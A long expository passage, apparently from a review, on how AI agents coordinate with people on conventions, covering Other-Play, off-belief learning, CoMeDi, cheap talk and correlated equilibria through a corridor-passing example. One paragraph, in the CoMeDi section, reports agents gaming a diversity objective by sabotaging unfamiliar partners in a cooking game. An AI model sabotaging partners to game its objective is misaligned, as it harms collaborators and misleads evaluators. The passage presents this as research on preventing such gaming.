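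A designer still has to decide how closely the policy should follow the data. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), which describes Hanabi agents trained in a similar way, suggests that an agent can drift away from human conventions if the penalty for departing from the data is too weak, but may fail to cope with new situations if the penalty is too strong.

### Separating the task from the partner

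An agent that learns a group's convention during training may have to start again when it meets someone who does things differently. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, try to avoid this by splitting the policy in two. One part represents the task and serves for every partner, and the other represents the conventions of a particular partner. When the agent is with partner i, the probability that it takes action a in situation s is

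π_i(a | s) = g_task(a | s) × g_i(a | z) / Z_i,

where z is a summary of the situation that the task part passes on, and Z_i makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Many different pairs of parts would give the same product. To settle which part learns what, Shih and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the task part towards the average of the agent's policies across all its training partners. Suppose a robot has trained with four people, three of whom keep right and one left. In the open corridor, its average policy is to keep right ¾ of the time. When a cleaning trolley blocks the right side, all four people go left, so its average policy is to always go left. The agent can therefore learn what the task requires from situations with one good action, where everyone does the same thing, and learn its partners' conventions from situations with several, where people differ.

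When a fifth person arrives, the robot reuses the trained task part, adds a new partner part, and trains both while interacting with that person. The task part already steers it left around the trolley. In the open corridor, it tries both sides, the right more often, until it has learned what this person does. If the new partner part's odds of left to right reach 99 to 1 while the task part's stay at 1 to 3, their product gives a 97% probability of keeping left.

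The method also depends on people carrying their conventions from one task to the next, which Shih and colleagues tested with 23 pairs. The partners sat in separate rooms and scored a point if both chose the same good option out of four. They had five tries at each of three problems, saw each other's choices after every try, and then moved on to three new problems. On the first try at a new problem with two good options, pairs did much better if the same two options had been good in an earlier problem. In simulations, the split policy with the averaging penalty generally adapted to new partners faster than the alternatives. Most of those partners were programs, though in one test Shih and colleagues built them from the study participants' choices.

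Two features of the method could cause trouble outside the laboratory. It treats a person's behaviour in different situations as unrelated, so a robot that learned someone's side in the corridor would have to learn their side on the stairs from scratch. It also depends on having varied training partners. If all four people had kept right in the open corridor, the average would have been to keep right every time, just as if the left had been blocked, and the robot would have filed a habit under the requirements of the task. (A reward model can make a similar error by mistaking habit for preference.)

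### Updating on a partner's moves

A robot can also keep an explicit probability for each equilibrium and revise it as the other person moves. Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play*, do this for two robot arms that reach for different objects on the same table, with a person controlling one of them. There are usually several equilibria, which differ in who goes first. The robot scores each equilibrium e as

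P(e) ∝ P_norm(e) × P_partner(e | moves so far).

The first factor is a social norm that the designers wrote in advance, under which the arm with the shortest clear path goes first. The second starts out equal for all equilibria, so the norm acts as the prior. The second factor then shifts towards equilibria that resemble what the partner has done.

In the corridor, the norm is the customary side. About four in five encounters in Goyal and colleagues' hallway study ended on that side, so suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.8 that the person will keep right and 0.2 that they will keep left. The person then takes a step to their left. Suppose that people who mean to keep left take such a step 70% of the time, and people who mean to keep right do so 20% of the time, perhaps to avoid a door. The probability that this person will keep left is now

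0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.14 / 0.30 ≈ 0.47.

The robot should still keep right, but only by a small margin. If a second step to the left is equally informative, the probability that the person will keep left rises to about 0.75, and the robot should change sides. If that probability had started at 0.5, one step would have raised it to 0.78. Starting from the norm saves time with people who follow it, but the robot needs an extra step to adjust to anyone who doesn't.

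A robot planning a path through open space has no ready-made list of equilibria to choose from. *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (2020) presents a way to build one by running a solver from many sampled starting strategies and collecting the equilibria it finds. The robot updates the probability of each equilibrium at every time step and follows the most likely one. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) applies Bayesian inference to norms that a group is expected to follow. Each agent starts with a prior over which norms the others share and revises it when it sees someone comply with a norm or break one. Because the norms are shared, what a robot learns from one resident also helps it with others.

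In 30 simulated trials with artificial partners, Bansal and colleagues' inferring robot finished about as quickly as a robot that always put itself first and needed far fewer emergency stops to prevent collisions. But in a pilot with six people, it needed more stops than either the selfish robot or one that always gave way. With those two robots, stops became less frequent over the trials, apparently because people learned what to expect. With the inferring robot, they rose at first and then levelled off. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to adapt to a partner whose behaviour keeps changing, although the robot could also react faster than the people, which may have affected the results. Six participants are too few to confirm this explanation, but it is plausible because people in the corridor are also trying to predict the robot.

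### Norms from a crossing game

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people. In the study, 96 people played a computer game in pairs, with one controlling a pedestrian and the other a vehicle on crossing paths. Each player could only speed up, slow down or hold their speed. Both started with 50 points and lost some whenever they changed speed, and the first to cross gained another 50. In a collision, the pedestrian's score became −150 and the vehicle's −100.

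From 3,456 of these encounters, Yang and colleagues extracted three principles that distinguished good crossings from bad ones:

- **Outcome predictability:** it becomes clear early on who will go first. They measured this by training a network to predict the outcome from the last second of play and tracking how uncertain its predictions were.
- **Value alignment:** one player presses ahead and the other gives way. They gave each player an angle from 0° (selfish) to 90° (altruistic), and in good crossings the two angles added up to about 90°.
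- **Advantage awareness:** the player who starts closer or faster usually goes first. When neither has a head start, the vehicle tends to, since it has less to lose in a collision.

They then wrote the principles into a prompt for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model. The model responded too slowly to play live, so they trained a small network to copy its decisions and had 24 new people play against the network. The combined score of person and AI was nearly four times as high as with a prompt that only described the game, and 43% higher than for pairs of people. In matches between programs, the network also beat agents trained to imitate the human players. The agent trained on only the best human crossings did worse than those also trained on poor ones, probably because its training data didn't show how people recover from a bad start.

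These results support giving an AI system knowledge of human norms, but much of the gain may come from caution. A collision leaves the pair with −250 points, while the smoothest possible crossing is worth 150, so the score depends heavily on avoiding crashes. One comparison prompt only told the model to put avoiding collisions ahead of getting across. The prompt with the three principles beat it by only 12%, so the cautious prompt was about 28% better than pairs of people (1.43 / 1.12).

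The comparison with human pairs has other weaknesses. The human pairs' scores came from the original 96 participants, not from the 24 who played against the AI. Yang and colleagues also paid the 96 by their final rank, which gave participants a reason to outscore one another even if that lowered their pair's total. One research group in Beijing collected all the data, so nobody yet knows whether the principles would work where pedestrians and drivers have different habits.

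Each player in the crossing game also prefers to go first, so they aren't purely indifferent between the two orders. The first to cross can finish with up to 100 points and the second with at most 50. Their preferences conflict, like those of the opposed partners who both wanted the same wall, and the principles help decide who gives way. Advantage awareness does this by using a difference between the players, such as a head start, but two people who meet in the middle of a corridor may have no such difference. The researchers also found these norms in the data and wrote them down, much as Bansal and colleagues' designers wrote their norm in advance, so the AI did not infer them from its partners.

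### When there is no convention, or the wrong data, or no time

Lerer and Peysakhovich's key assumption is that the group already has a stable convention. A newly opened building may not have one, and then the robot will see people going both left and right. It can still try to learn what each person does, but that person may also be trying to learn from the robot. Boutilier works through a case where each party counts the other's past moves, starting from one imaginary move to each side. Suppose the person first goes left and the robot goes right, so they clash. The robot's count for the person is now two lefts to one right, so it expects left with probability ⅔ and switches. The person does the same, and they clash again. The counts are now level, so both choose at random.

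They therefore get a fresh chance to match at every second encounter, and the probability that they are still clashing after five is 1 in 8. Once they match, each further match confirms what both expect. Chance selects the convention, since there was nothing to infer. Boutilier also considers agents that see only where the other ended up, when moves sometimes go wrong. Their counts may then never be exactly level, and they can keep swapping sides until one of their moves goes wrong, so more reliable agents take longer to coordinate. *NestRL* (2026) likewise warns that when people and robots both adapt, they may not reach a shared equilibrium. It proposes that the robot go beyond inference by predicting how the person will adapt and steering them both towards one.

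A different problem arises when the data come from another group. A robot that has watched 100 people keep right in one building may move to a building where everyone keeps left. If it keeps adding to the same count, it will switch only after seeing 101 people keep left. It can learn much faster by assuming that each building has a convention. Suppose it considers two possibilities, that 95% of people here keep right or that 95% keep left, and gives the first a probability of 99%. The odds in favour of a left-keeping building start at 1:99, and each person who keeps left multiplies them by 19 (0.95 / 0.05). After two such people the odds are about 3.6:1, and the robot should keep left.

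This works only if the robot can tell that it has entered a new building and still considers the left-hand convention possible. Identifying the right group may not require detailed records of what its members do in each situation. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) uses the example of a French driver watching English traffic, and presents a method that learns mostly from the overall pattern of a group's behaviour, with few examples of which action goes with which situation.

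Time is the hardest constraint to remove. In the worked example, the robot needed to see two of the person's steps to recognise someone who departs from custom. There is time for that in a corridor, but there may not be when two vehicles meet at speed. The robot then has to act on its prior, so it does well only if it already knows the local convention. Waiting for more evidence also deprives the other person of evidence about what the robot will do, so if both wait, neither learns anything.

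## The view that AI should be able to work without knowing the convention

A robot may have to act before it has seen its partner do anything, and it may meet that partner only once. Researchers call this problem zero-shot coordination. The agents train separately and meet for a single episode, without exchanging plans beforehand. Their designers can agree in advance on a general training method, but not on what the agents will do. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, introduced the problem in this form and asked which method the designers should agree on. Their example is car makers whose self-driving vehicles meet in traffic situations that nobody foresaw.

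The standard test compares an agent's score in self-play with its score in cross-play, where its partner comes from a separate training run. Agents trained by ordinary self-play fail this test in the corridor, because each run settles on a side by chance. Some researchers try to train agents that avoid arbitrary conventions. Others train agents with so many conventions that a new partner's convention is likely to be familiar.

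### Avoiding arbitrary choices with Other-Play

Hu and colleagues explain their method with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. If every lever gives a reward of 1 and the levers have no shared labels, the strangers can only guess, and they earn 0.1 on average. In a second version, one lever gives 0.9 and the other nine still give 1. An agent trained in self-play will settle on one of the nine, and so will a separately trained partner. They will match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. If both pulled the 0.9 lever, they would earn 0.9 every time.

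Other-Play changes the training objective so that agents find the odd lever. It uses the symmetries of a task, which are relabellings of its actions, observations and states that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry. Self-play looks for the policies π¹ and π² with the highest expected reward J(π¹, π²). Other-Play maximises

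J_OP(π) = E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ],

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random and φ(π²) is the partner's policy after that relabelling. In practice, the program shuffles the labels separately for each agent at the start of every training episode. A pair that has settled on the third lever now earns only 1/9, because one agent's third lever could be any of the other's nine. The odd lever earns 0.9 under every reshuffling.

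Pulling the odd lever is a good choice only if enough partners pull it too. If a share p of partners pull it and the rest pick among the other nine at random, the odd lever yields an average reward of 0.9p and each of the others yields (1 − p)/9. The odd lever is better once p exceeds about 11%. An agent that meets only partners trained in self-play should pick one of the nine, as Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) note in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*.

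Hu and colleagues also tested Other-Play in Hanabi, where swapping the card colours leaves the game unchanged. Their best agents without Other-Play scored 24.09 out of 25 in self-play but 17.65 in cross-play, and adding Other-Play raised the cross-play score to 22.07. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

Other-Play requires the designer to list the symmetries, and it doesn't remove every arbitrary convention. One Other-Play agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". This code still works when the colours are shuffled, but a stranger couldn't guess it.

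### Off-belief learning

A code like this works only if the partner reads more into a hint than the hint itself reveals. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, control how much an agent may read into earlier moves. The agent learns a policy π₁ as if all past moves had come from a fixed policy π₀ and everyone will follow π₁ from now on. If τ is what the agent has observed and h is a complete history that would fit it, the value of action a is

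Q(a | τ) = Σ_h P(h | τ, π₀) × [reward now + expected later reward under π₁].

The agent then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where a small T makes it nearly always take the best one. At level 1, π₀ moves at random. Random moves give no evidence of what a player knows, so the agent relies only on the facts that a move reveals directly. If its partner hints that a card is green, the agent learns only that the card is green.

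Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, but Bob can decline to guess and earn 0.5. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off for free, end the game and earn 1 point, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet. In self-play, agents learn to use the light as a code and earn 10. But "on" means cat in about half the runs and dog in the others, so agents from different runs average about 0 when paired.

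At level 1, Bob treats the light as a random act. A guess is then worth 0 to him on average, so he would decline to guess. Using the light is therefore worth 0.5 to Alice, while ending the game is worth 1 and removing the barrier is worth 10 − 5 = 5. She removes the barrier, so separately trained agents earn 5 when they play together.

Each level after the first uses the previous level's policy as its π₀. A level-2 agent can infer that a partner who avoids a promising move probably knows a reason not to make it. Fukushima and Puphal report that the gap they use to measure reliance on conventions in Hanabi grows from 1.6 percentage points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. Separate training runs still agree because each π₀ leads to exactly one π₁, which Hu and colleagues prove for the case where players take turns and T is fixed. In Hanabi, level 4 scored 23.76 in cross-play, compared with 21.77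 for Other-Play on the same kind of network. Paired with an agent trained to imitate human players, level 4 scored 16.76 and Other-Play scored 8.55.

### Training with many conventions

The alternative is to collect a varied set of conventions and train an agent on all of them. Variety is harder to define than it looks. Two cooks who take different routes round a kitchen behave differently, but they may still work well with the same partner. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, therefore count two conventions as different if agents that follow them do badly together. Their method, CoMeDi, adds conventions one at a time. The nth convention π_n maximises

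J(π_n, π_n) − α J(π_n, π*) + β J_M(π_n, π*),

where π* is whichever earlier convention works best with the new one. The first term is the self-play reward, the second penalises success in cross-play, and the third is the reward from what Sarkar and colleagues call mixed play.

Suppose the first convention in the corridor is to keep right, and α is 1. Without the third term, a second convention that also kept right would score 1 − 1 = 0, while one that kept left would score 1 − 0 = 1, so training would find the left-hand convention.

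In longer tasks, an agent can lower its cross-play score by sabotaging unfamiliar partners. In a cooking game, for example, it might start by putting a plate in an odd place. The agent cooperates if its partner picks up the plate, as a copy of itself would, and otherwise ruins the game. The low score makes the agent look as if it follows a new convention, although it may cook exactly as before.

Mixed play removes the advantage of this trick. Each episode begins with a random-length stretch of moves drawn from a mixture of self-play and cross-play. The program then switches to self-play without notice, and only the reward from that point on counts towards J_M. An agent whose plate has stayed where it was can no longer conclude that it is playing with a stranger, and if it sabotages the game, it may lose reward it is supposed to earn. Sarkar and colleagues tested this in a game where two agents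 move along a short line and score by landing on the same spot. An agent deliberately stepped off the line in 16% of cross-play games without mixed play, and in none with β at 0.5. With β at 1, the new convention became too compatible with the first, matching it perfectly in 24% of games.

The user study used a single agent trained to imitate all the conventions in the collection while also playing well with itself. Twenty-five people played with it in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver as many dishes as they can.

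| Partner | Average score with people |
|---|---|
| Agent trained in self-play | 2.08 |
| Agent trained on statistically varied behaviour | 2.24 |
| CoMeDi without mixed play | 2.48 |
| Expert human | 3.25 |
| CoMeDi | 3.68 |

Sarkar and colleagues estimated which of eight conventions each participant was following. Of the 25 participants, 20 mostly followed the first convention, the one that plain self-play had found, yet the self-play agent had the lowest score. No participant kept to a single convention throughout, so much of CoMeDi's advantage probably came from working well when people departed from their usual convention.

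### Adapting from recent play

The CoMeDi agent doesn't remember earlier games with the same person. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) present an agent that does, the Coordination Transformer. They first trained artificial partners with hidden preferences, such as a reward for standing still or a penalty for picking up dishes, and then trained a best-response agent for each partner. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then learned to predict the best-response agent's next action from the current situation and five earlier episodes. When the transformer plays with someone new, its weights stay fixed and only the record of recent episodes changes.

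The Coordination Transformer averaged 68.8 points with artificial partners in five Overcooked kitchens, compared with 56.3 for the next best method. It improved over about the first 15 episodes. When Wang and colleagues suddenly replaced its partner with one that had different preferences, it recovered within six episodes.

They also had 36 people play eight rounds with each of four agents. The Coordination Transformer averaged 63.5 points and the runner-up 53.0, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Half the participants (18) chose the Coordination Transformer as the best partner. With artificial partners in the same kitchen, it had scored slightly below two of the agents it beat with people, so tests with artificial partners can be a poor guide to which agent people will work with best.

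In deployment, the Coordination Transformer starts with an empty record, so it has little information about a partner in a first encounter. It performed worse when the record was extended beyond five episodes, apparently because old episodes no longer matched the partner's behavior. The method also comes close to inferring the partner's convention, although it doesn't need data about a particular group beforehand.

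Other recent work widens the range of partners and situations an agent can handle. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) blocks off parts of the task in simulation so that the agent encounters many kinds of imperfect partner. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to estimate where a partner they cannot see is and what it tends to do.

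### When the options are fully symmetric

The corridor has no odd lever. Swapping left and right is a symmetry, so under Other-Play the partner's policy is reversed in half the training episodes. If the robot keeps right with probability q, its expected reward is

½ [q² + (1 − q)²] + ½ [2q(1 − q)] = ½.

The answer is ½ for every q, so training gives the robot no reason to prefer one policy to another.

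Off-belief learning does no better. Hu and colleagues note that when both players move at once in a game like the corridor, their method is identical to self-play and may reach either equilibrium. They suggest having the players move in turn, with the first move hidden from the second player. At level 1, the second player then treats the first move as random and has no preference between left and right. The first player therefore has no preference either, and both choose at random. Separate runs now produce the same policy, but the players still clash half the time.

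A newer method, which gives agents an unusually large bonus for randomness during training, has the same difficulty. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) reports that this bonus often makes separately trained agents compatible, even if nobody lists the symmetries. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) credits the method with the best cross-play results in Hanabi. But in that paper's test of whether two agents could pick the same card out of five, neither this method nor Other-Play did better than chance in cross-play.

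Benintendi and colleagues solved the card game by letting each agent see where its partner was looking. The agents had seven steps to look at the cards before choosing in private, and they learned to look at the same card as their partner. Separately trained agents then matched 82% of the time. Other-Play was still necessary, since without it the agents used arbitrary codes and matched agents they hadn't trained with only by chance. All the partners were artificial. A robot in a corridor would have to track a person's gaze and show its own in a way the person could read.

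Training with many conventions doesn't remove the need to guess either when both sides choose only once and at the same time. A robot that has practised equally with people who keep left and people who keep right has learned to pass both, but it still has to move before it can tell which kind of person it is facing.

A safe alternative can also help. Treutlein and colleagues describe robots that can slow down instead of swerving. If stopping to let the person pass is worth 0.8 because of the delay, it is equivalent to the odd lever, and Other-Play selects it over a coin toss worth ½.

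### What separately built agents can agree on

Two companies could give their robots the same correct reward, and the robots could still follow different equilibria. Neither company would notice by testing its robot with copies of itself, because the problem appears only when the two companies' robots interact. Treutlein and colleagues formalise this as the label-free coordination game, in which the players are the designers. Each designer receives a randomly relabelled copy of the task, trains a full joint strategy and keeps one party's part of it. The designers' common payoff is the expected reward when those parts are played together in the original task. The label-free coordination problem is to find the learning algorithm that gives the highest payoff when every designer uses it.

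Other-Play is not optimal here, because its objective can have several incompatible solutions. Suppose two parties meet in the corridor twice, gaining 1 for a pass and losing 1 for a clash, and see each other's first choice. They have to choose at random the first time. If they pass, they can both repeat their choices or both switch sides, and either rule guarantees another pass. If they clash, they choose at random again. Their expected total is ½ if both follow the same rule. But if one repeats and the other switches, every first pass leads to a clash, and the expected total is −½. In experiments with an equivalent lever game, Treutlein and colleagues found that Other-Play learned each rule about equally often.

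They prove that the algorithm becomes optimal with a tie-breaking function, which ranks the solutions so that every designer picks the same one. They compute the ranking with a randomly initialised neural network that all the designers share. They see this as a failure of the formalism, because sharing an arbitrary ranking is much like agreeing on a lever. They would rather let designers share only high-level ideas, such as a preference for simple rules, which would favour repeating. But they admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

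Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tried sharing ideas of this kind among language models. They first had models play the cat-and-dog game without these ideas, though the prompt explained that the partner would be a separately built agent. Most pairs scored well below the 5 points they could have earned by removing the barrier. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on to mean cat, GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog, and each described its own reading as the natural one. Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy made matters worse. Its rate of removing the barrier as Alice fell from about 75% to about 5%, and it usually turned on the light whichever animal it saw.

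More capable models were not reliably better at removing the barrier. Qwen3-14B usually removed it, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

Hayler and colleagues then gave every model a short written principle: avoid any action that relies on a convention that could be swapped for an equivalent one. With this principle, the models consistently removed the barrier. Across nine small games, it reduced failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It made results worse in games where the players had time to establish a convention as they played, because the models kept taking the safe option. Off-belief learning would have the same fault at level 1, since an agent that treats past moves as random cannot learn from a successful one, such as having just passed the same person on the right in the corridor.

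### When people share labels or habits

Methods that ignore labels also discard useful information. In one of Hayler and colleagues' games, the players had to match the letters A and C to the numbers 1 and 2. Models that wrote their strategies as computer code nearly always used alphabetical order and coordinated almost perfectly. Other-Play and off-belief learning would have chosen a safe option with a lower reward, because neither uses alphabetical order.

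Labels can also mislead, because they help only when both players notice them and give them the same priority. When one lever paid 1.01 and another had a big red arrow, Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payment, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. Alphabetical order fails if one player reads the rules in English and the other in German, where *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

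Habits are a more dependable cue in the corridor, since most encounters in Goyal and colleagues' hallway study ended on the customary side. A robot trained with Other-Play has no reason to start on that side, because its training treated left and right as interchangeable. The designer could remove the left-right swap from the list of symmetries, but Other-Play would then become ordinary self-play, which would settle on a side by chance.

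## The view that AI should propose a convention

A robot that says "I'll keep right" as a person approaches doesn't need a record of local habits or a rule for breaking ties. If the person is indifferent, they lose nothing by keeping right, and the message removes the risk of a clash. The advantage over guessing grows with the number of conventions, since a message works just as well for ten conventions as for two.

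Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, illustrate this with two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who are driving separately and want to eat together. Their town has three equally good restaurants, where a shared meal is worth 3 to each of them, and a worse one at the railway station, where it is worth 1. If each picks one of the good three at random, they meet one time in three and each earn 1 on average. If both go to the station because it stands out, they always meet but also earn 1. If Susan says where she is going, they can each earn 3. Farrell and Rabin argue that focal points are seldom the best choice because nobody has tailored them to the situation, and that people who need to coordinate in small groups can usually just talk.

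### Why the person can believe the message

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. It's always consistent for people to ignore such messages. If listeners ignore everything, speakers have no reason to say anything meaningful, and the listeners are then right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin consider this outcome absurd for people who share a language. They assume that a listener starts from the literal meaning and then asks whether the speaker has a reason to mislead. In the corridor, the robot's payoff depends on its plan and on whether the person believes "I'll keep right":

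| Robot's plan | Person believes the message and keeps right | Person disbelieves it and keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep right** | 1 | 0 |
| **Keep left** | 0 | 1 |

A message is self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed does best by acting on it. The middle column shows that the robot's message is self-committing, since the robot earns 1 by keeping right and 0 by keeping left. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants to be believed only when the message is true. The rows show that the robot's message is also self-signalling, since being believed helps a robot that plans to keep right and hurts one that plans to keep left.

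Some messages are self-committing without being self-signalling. Farrell and Rabin take an example from Robert Aumann, in which two hunters earn 9 each if both hunt a stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter earns nothing and the other earns 8. "I'll hunt the stag" is self-committing because a hunter whose partner believes it earns 9 by hunting the stag and 8 by hunting rabbits. It is not self-signalling because a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits also wants her partner to believe it, since she then earns 8 instead of 7. Aumann concluded that the message conveys nothing, but participants in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) usually believed such messages. The corridor robot has no comparable reason to mislead, because it gains nothing when the person makes a mistake.

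An honest message can still fail if the person misunderstands it. When the robot says "I'll keep right", someone facing it may take "right" to mean their own right-hand side of the corridor, move left to make room, and end up in front of the robot. Two messages can also conflict. If the person says "I'll keep left" just as the robot says "I'll keep right", each message is credible alone, but together they don't settle who will pass on which side. This can't happen if only one of them speaks. Farrell and Rabin compare this conflict to two people on a pavement who keep stepping the same way.

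### Traffic lights and correlated equilibrium

The proposal can also come from a third party. Roth (2017), in *NETS 412*, a set of lecture notes on game theory, uses the example of two drivers at a crossing:

| | Driver 2 stops | Driver 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 stops** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Driver 1 goes** | 1, 0 | −100, −100 |

The game has two pure equilibria, in each of which one driver goes and the other waits. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver goes with probability 1/101, so the risk of a crash cancels the gain from going. The drivers then earn 0 on average and occasionally crash. A traffic light that gives one driver green and the other red, with each equally likely to get green, earns each driver ½ on average and prevents crashes. Separate coin tosses couldn't achieve this, because both drivers would go a quarter of the time.

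Obeying the light is each driver's best reply even without police. A driver who sees red knows that the other has green and will go, so stopping is worth 0 and going is worth −100. A driver who sees green knows that the other will stop, so going is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0.

Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, introduced such correlated equilibria. In the standard form, a device draws a joint strategy a from a known distribution and tells each party i its own part, a_i. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if, for every recommendation a_i and every alternative b_i,

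E[u_i(a_i, a_−i) | a_i] ≥ E[u_i(b_i, a_−i) | a_i],

where u_i is the party's payoff and a_−i stands for what the device tells the others. Nobody gains by disobeying, provided the others obey. In the corridor, any lottery between "both left" and "both right" meets this condition, and so does always recommending the right.

Recommendations can achieve more if each party hears only its own. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, a review of Aumann's paper, describe one of his examples:

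| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |
| **Middle** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 3, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

A mediator picks top-left, top-right or bottom-left with equal probability and tells each player only their own move. If the row player hears "top", the column player is equally likely to have heard "left" or "right". Top is then worth 4 on average, bottom 3.5 and middle 1.5, so the row player obeys. If the row player hears "bottom", the column player must have heard "left", and bottom is worth 7, the highest payoff available. The same reasoning applies to the column player. Each earns 5 on average, while the best Nash equilibrium gives each 4⅔. If the mediator announced "top-left" to both, either could get 7 by deviating. The corridor robot can announce the whole plan because the person wants the same thing it does.

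In theory, the signals can be any symbols that everyone reads the same way. Duffy, Lai and Lim (2016), in *Coordination via correlation*, point out that arbitrary symbols create a second coordination problem, and their participants coordinated more easily when the signal named an action. A robot should therefore show an arrow rather than a blue light whose meaning people would have to learn.

### Proposing by movement

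A robot can also propose a side by moving towards it early. Suppose that, while still far away, it drifts right in 90% of the encounters where it then keeps right and in 10% of those where it keeps left. A person who thought both sides equally likely before seeing the drift should be 90% sure that the robot will keep right. The drift also begins to carry out the plan, unlike a spoken message, so reversing it takes time.

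In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) train agents that can propose a convention through their actions. They argue that agents trained only with partners who each follow one fixed convention learn to follow every partner, even one who is willing to switch. They first train a group of agents that each follow a single convention, then a second group that can each adapt to several conventions but not all. The final agent practises with both groups, so it learns to try a convention and see whether its partner follows. When conventions differed in value and the partner stuck to the worst one, this agent held out for three to six moves before giving in, while most of the other agents gave in within three.

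The tests relevant to indifferent people are those in which every convention gave the same reward. The table compares the version of ConventionPlay that did better overall with whichever other method did best. "Adaptive" partners could follow several conventions.

| Task | Fixed partner: ConventionPlay | Fixed partner: best other | Adaptive partner: ConventionPlay | Adaptive partner: best other |
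|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the same action | 94.4 | 95.6 | 85.5 | 72.0 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 91.1 | 97.5 | 93.5 | 94.4 |
| Building an object together | 83.1 | 90.0 | 83.2 | 82.7 |

Sriraman and colleagues describe the equal-payoff results as parity, but the averages are more mixed. ConventionPlay was somewhat behind with fixed partners and well ahead in one task with adaptive ones. In the building task, one rival method scored 88 with fixed partners but only 9 with adaptive ones. Sriraman and colleagues attribute such collapses to a deadlock in which each agent repeats noncommittal actions while waiting for the other to commit. When conventions differed in value, ConventionPlay gained 10–50% with adaptive partners and lost up to 5% with fixed ones. All the partners were programs, so the results don't show how people would react to a robot that holds out for several moves.

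### Letting the person name the convention

Designers can leave the choice to the person, who might say "keep right". Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, use such an instruction to steer training towards one equilibrium. They explain the method with a game called Say-Select. Five balls are each worth +1 or −1, and only Alice can see the values. She says a number from 1 to 5, and Bob either picks up a ball or ends the game. After Bob collects a ball's value, the ball goes back on the table worth −1.

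The natural strategy is for Bob to pick up the ball Alice names and to quit when she repeats a number. But any shared code would work just as well. For example, "three" could mean ball five. Ordinary reinforcement learning settles on different codes in different runs.

Hu and Sadigh gave Bob the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner". A language model read it together with the number Alice had just said, and assigned each of Bob's possible actions a probability, p_LLM. During training, Bob usually chose the action with the highest value of

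Q(τ, a) + λ log p_LLM(a | τ, instruction),

where Q is his current estimate of the reward that action a will bring after the observations τ. The constant λ, set at 0.25, determines how much the instruction counts. The language model couldn't work out when to quit, since it saw only Alice's latest number. Bob learned that from the rewards, because a repeated number meant that no good balls were left. All ten training runs reached the natural strategy.

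In the corridor, suppose the instruction "keep right" leads the language model to give right a probability of 0.9 and left 0.1. Right then gets an advantage of 0.25 × ln 9, or about 0.55. This breaks a tie between two equally good sides, but if a trolley blocks the right, going left is worth 1 more, so the robot still goes left. The language model's probabilities play the same role as the reference policy in ordinary fine-tuning, except that a person deliberately shapes them with an instruction.

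Hu and Sadigh also trained Hanabi agents to follow one of two conventions. In the first, a hint about colour marks a card to play and a hint about rank marks a card to save, and the second reverses these meanings. Ten people each played one game under each of three conditions:

| Partner | Average score out of 25 | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained without an instruction | 9.80 | 5 of 10 |
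| Instructed agent, instruction hidden from the person | 7.80 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction shown to the person | 18.70 | 1 of 10 |

A lost game scores 0. In the games people didn't lose, average scores were close, at about 19.6, 19.5 and 20.8, so knowing the convention mainly prevented losses. Training an agent on a sensible convention didn't help by itself, because the person also had to know the convention. Hu and Sadigh wrote the instructions themselves and showed them to the players, so the study is better evidence for announcing a convention than for letting people choose one.

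Their method also needs the instruction before training starts. Adding the language model's probabilities to an already trained agent did little to improve its coordination with instructed agents. To obey "keep left" on the spot, a robot would need to have learned both conventions beforehand.
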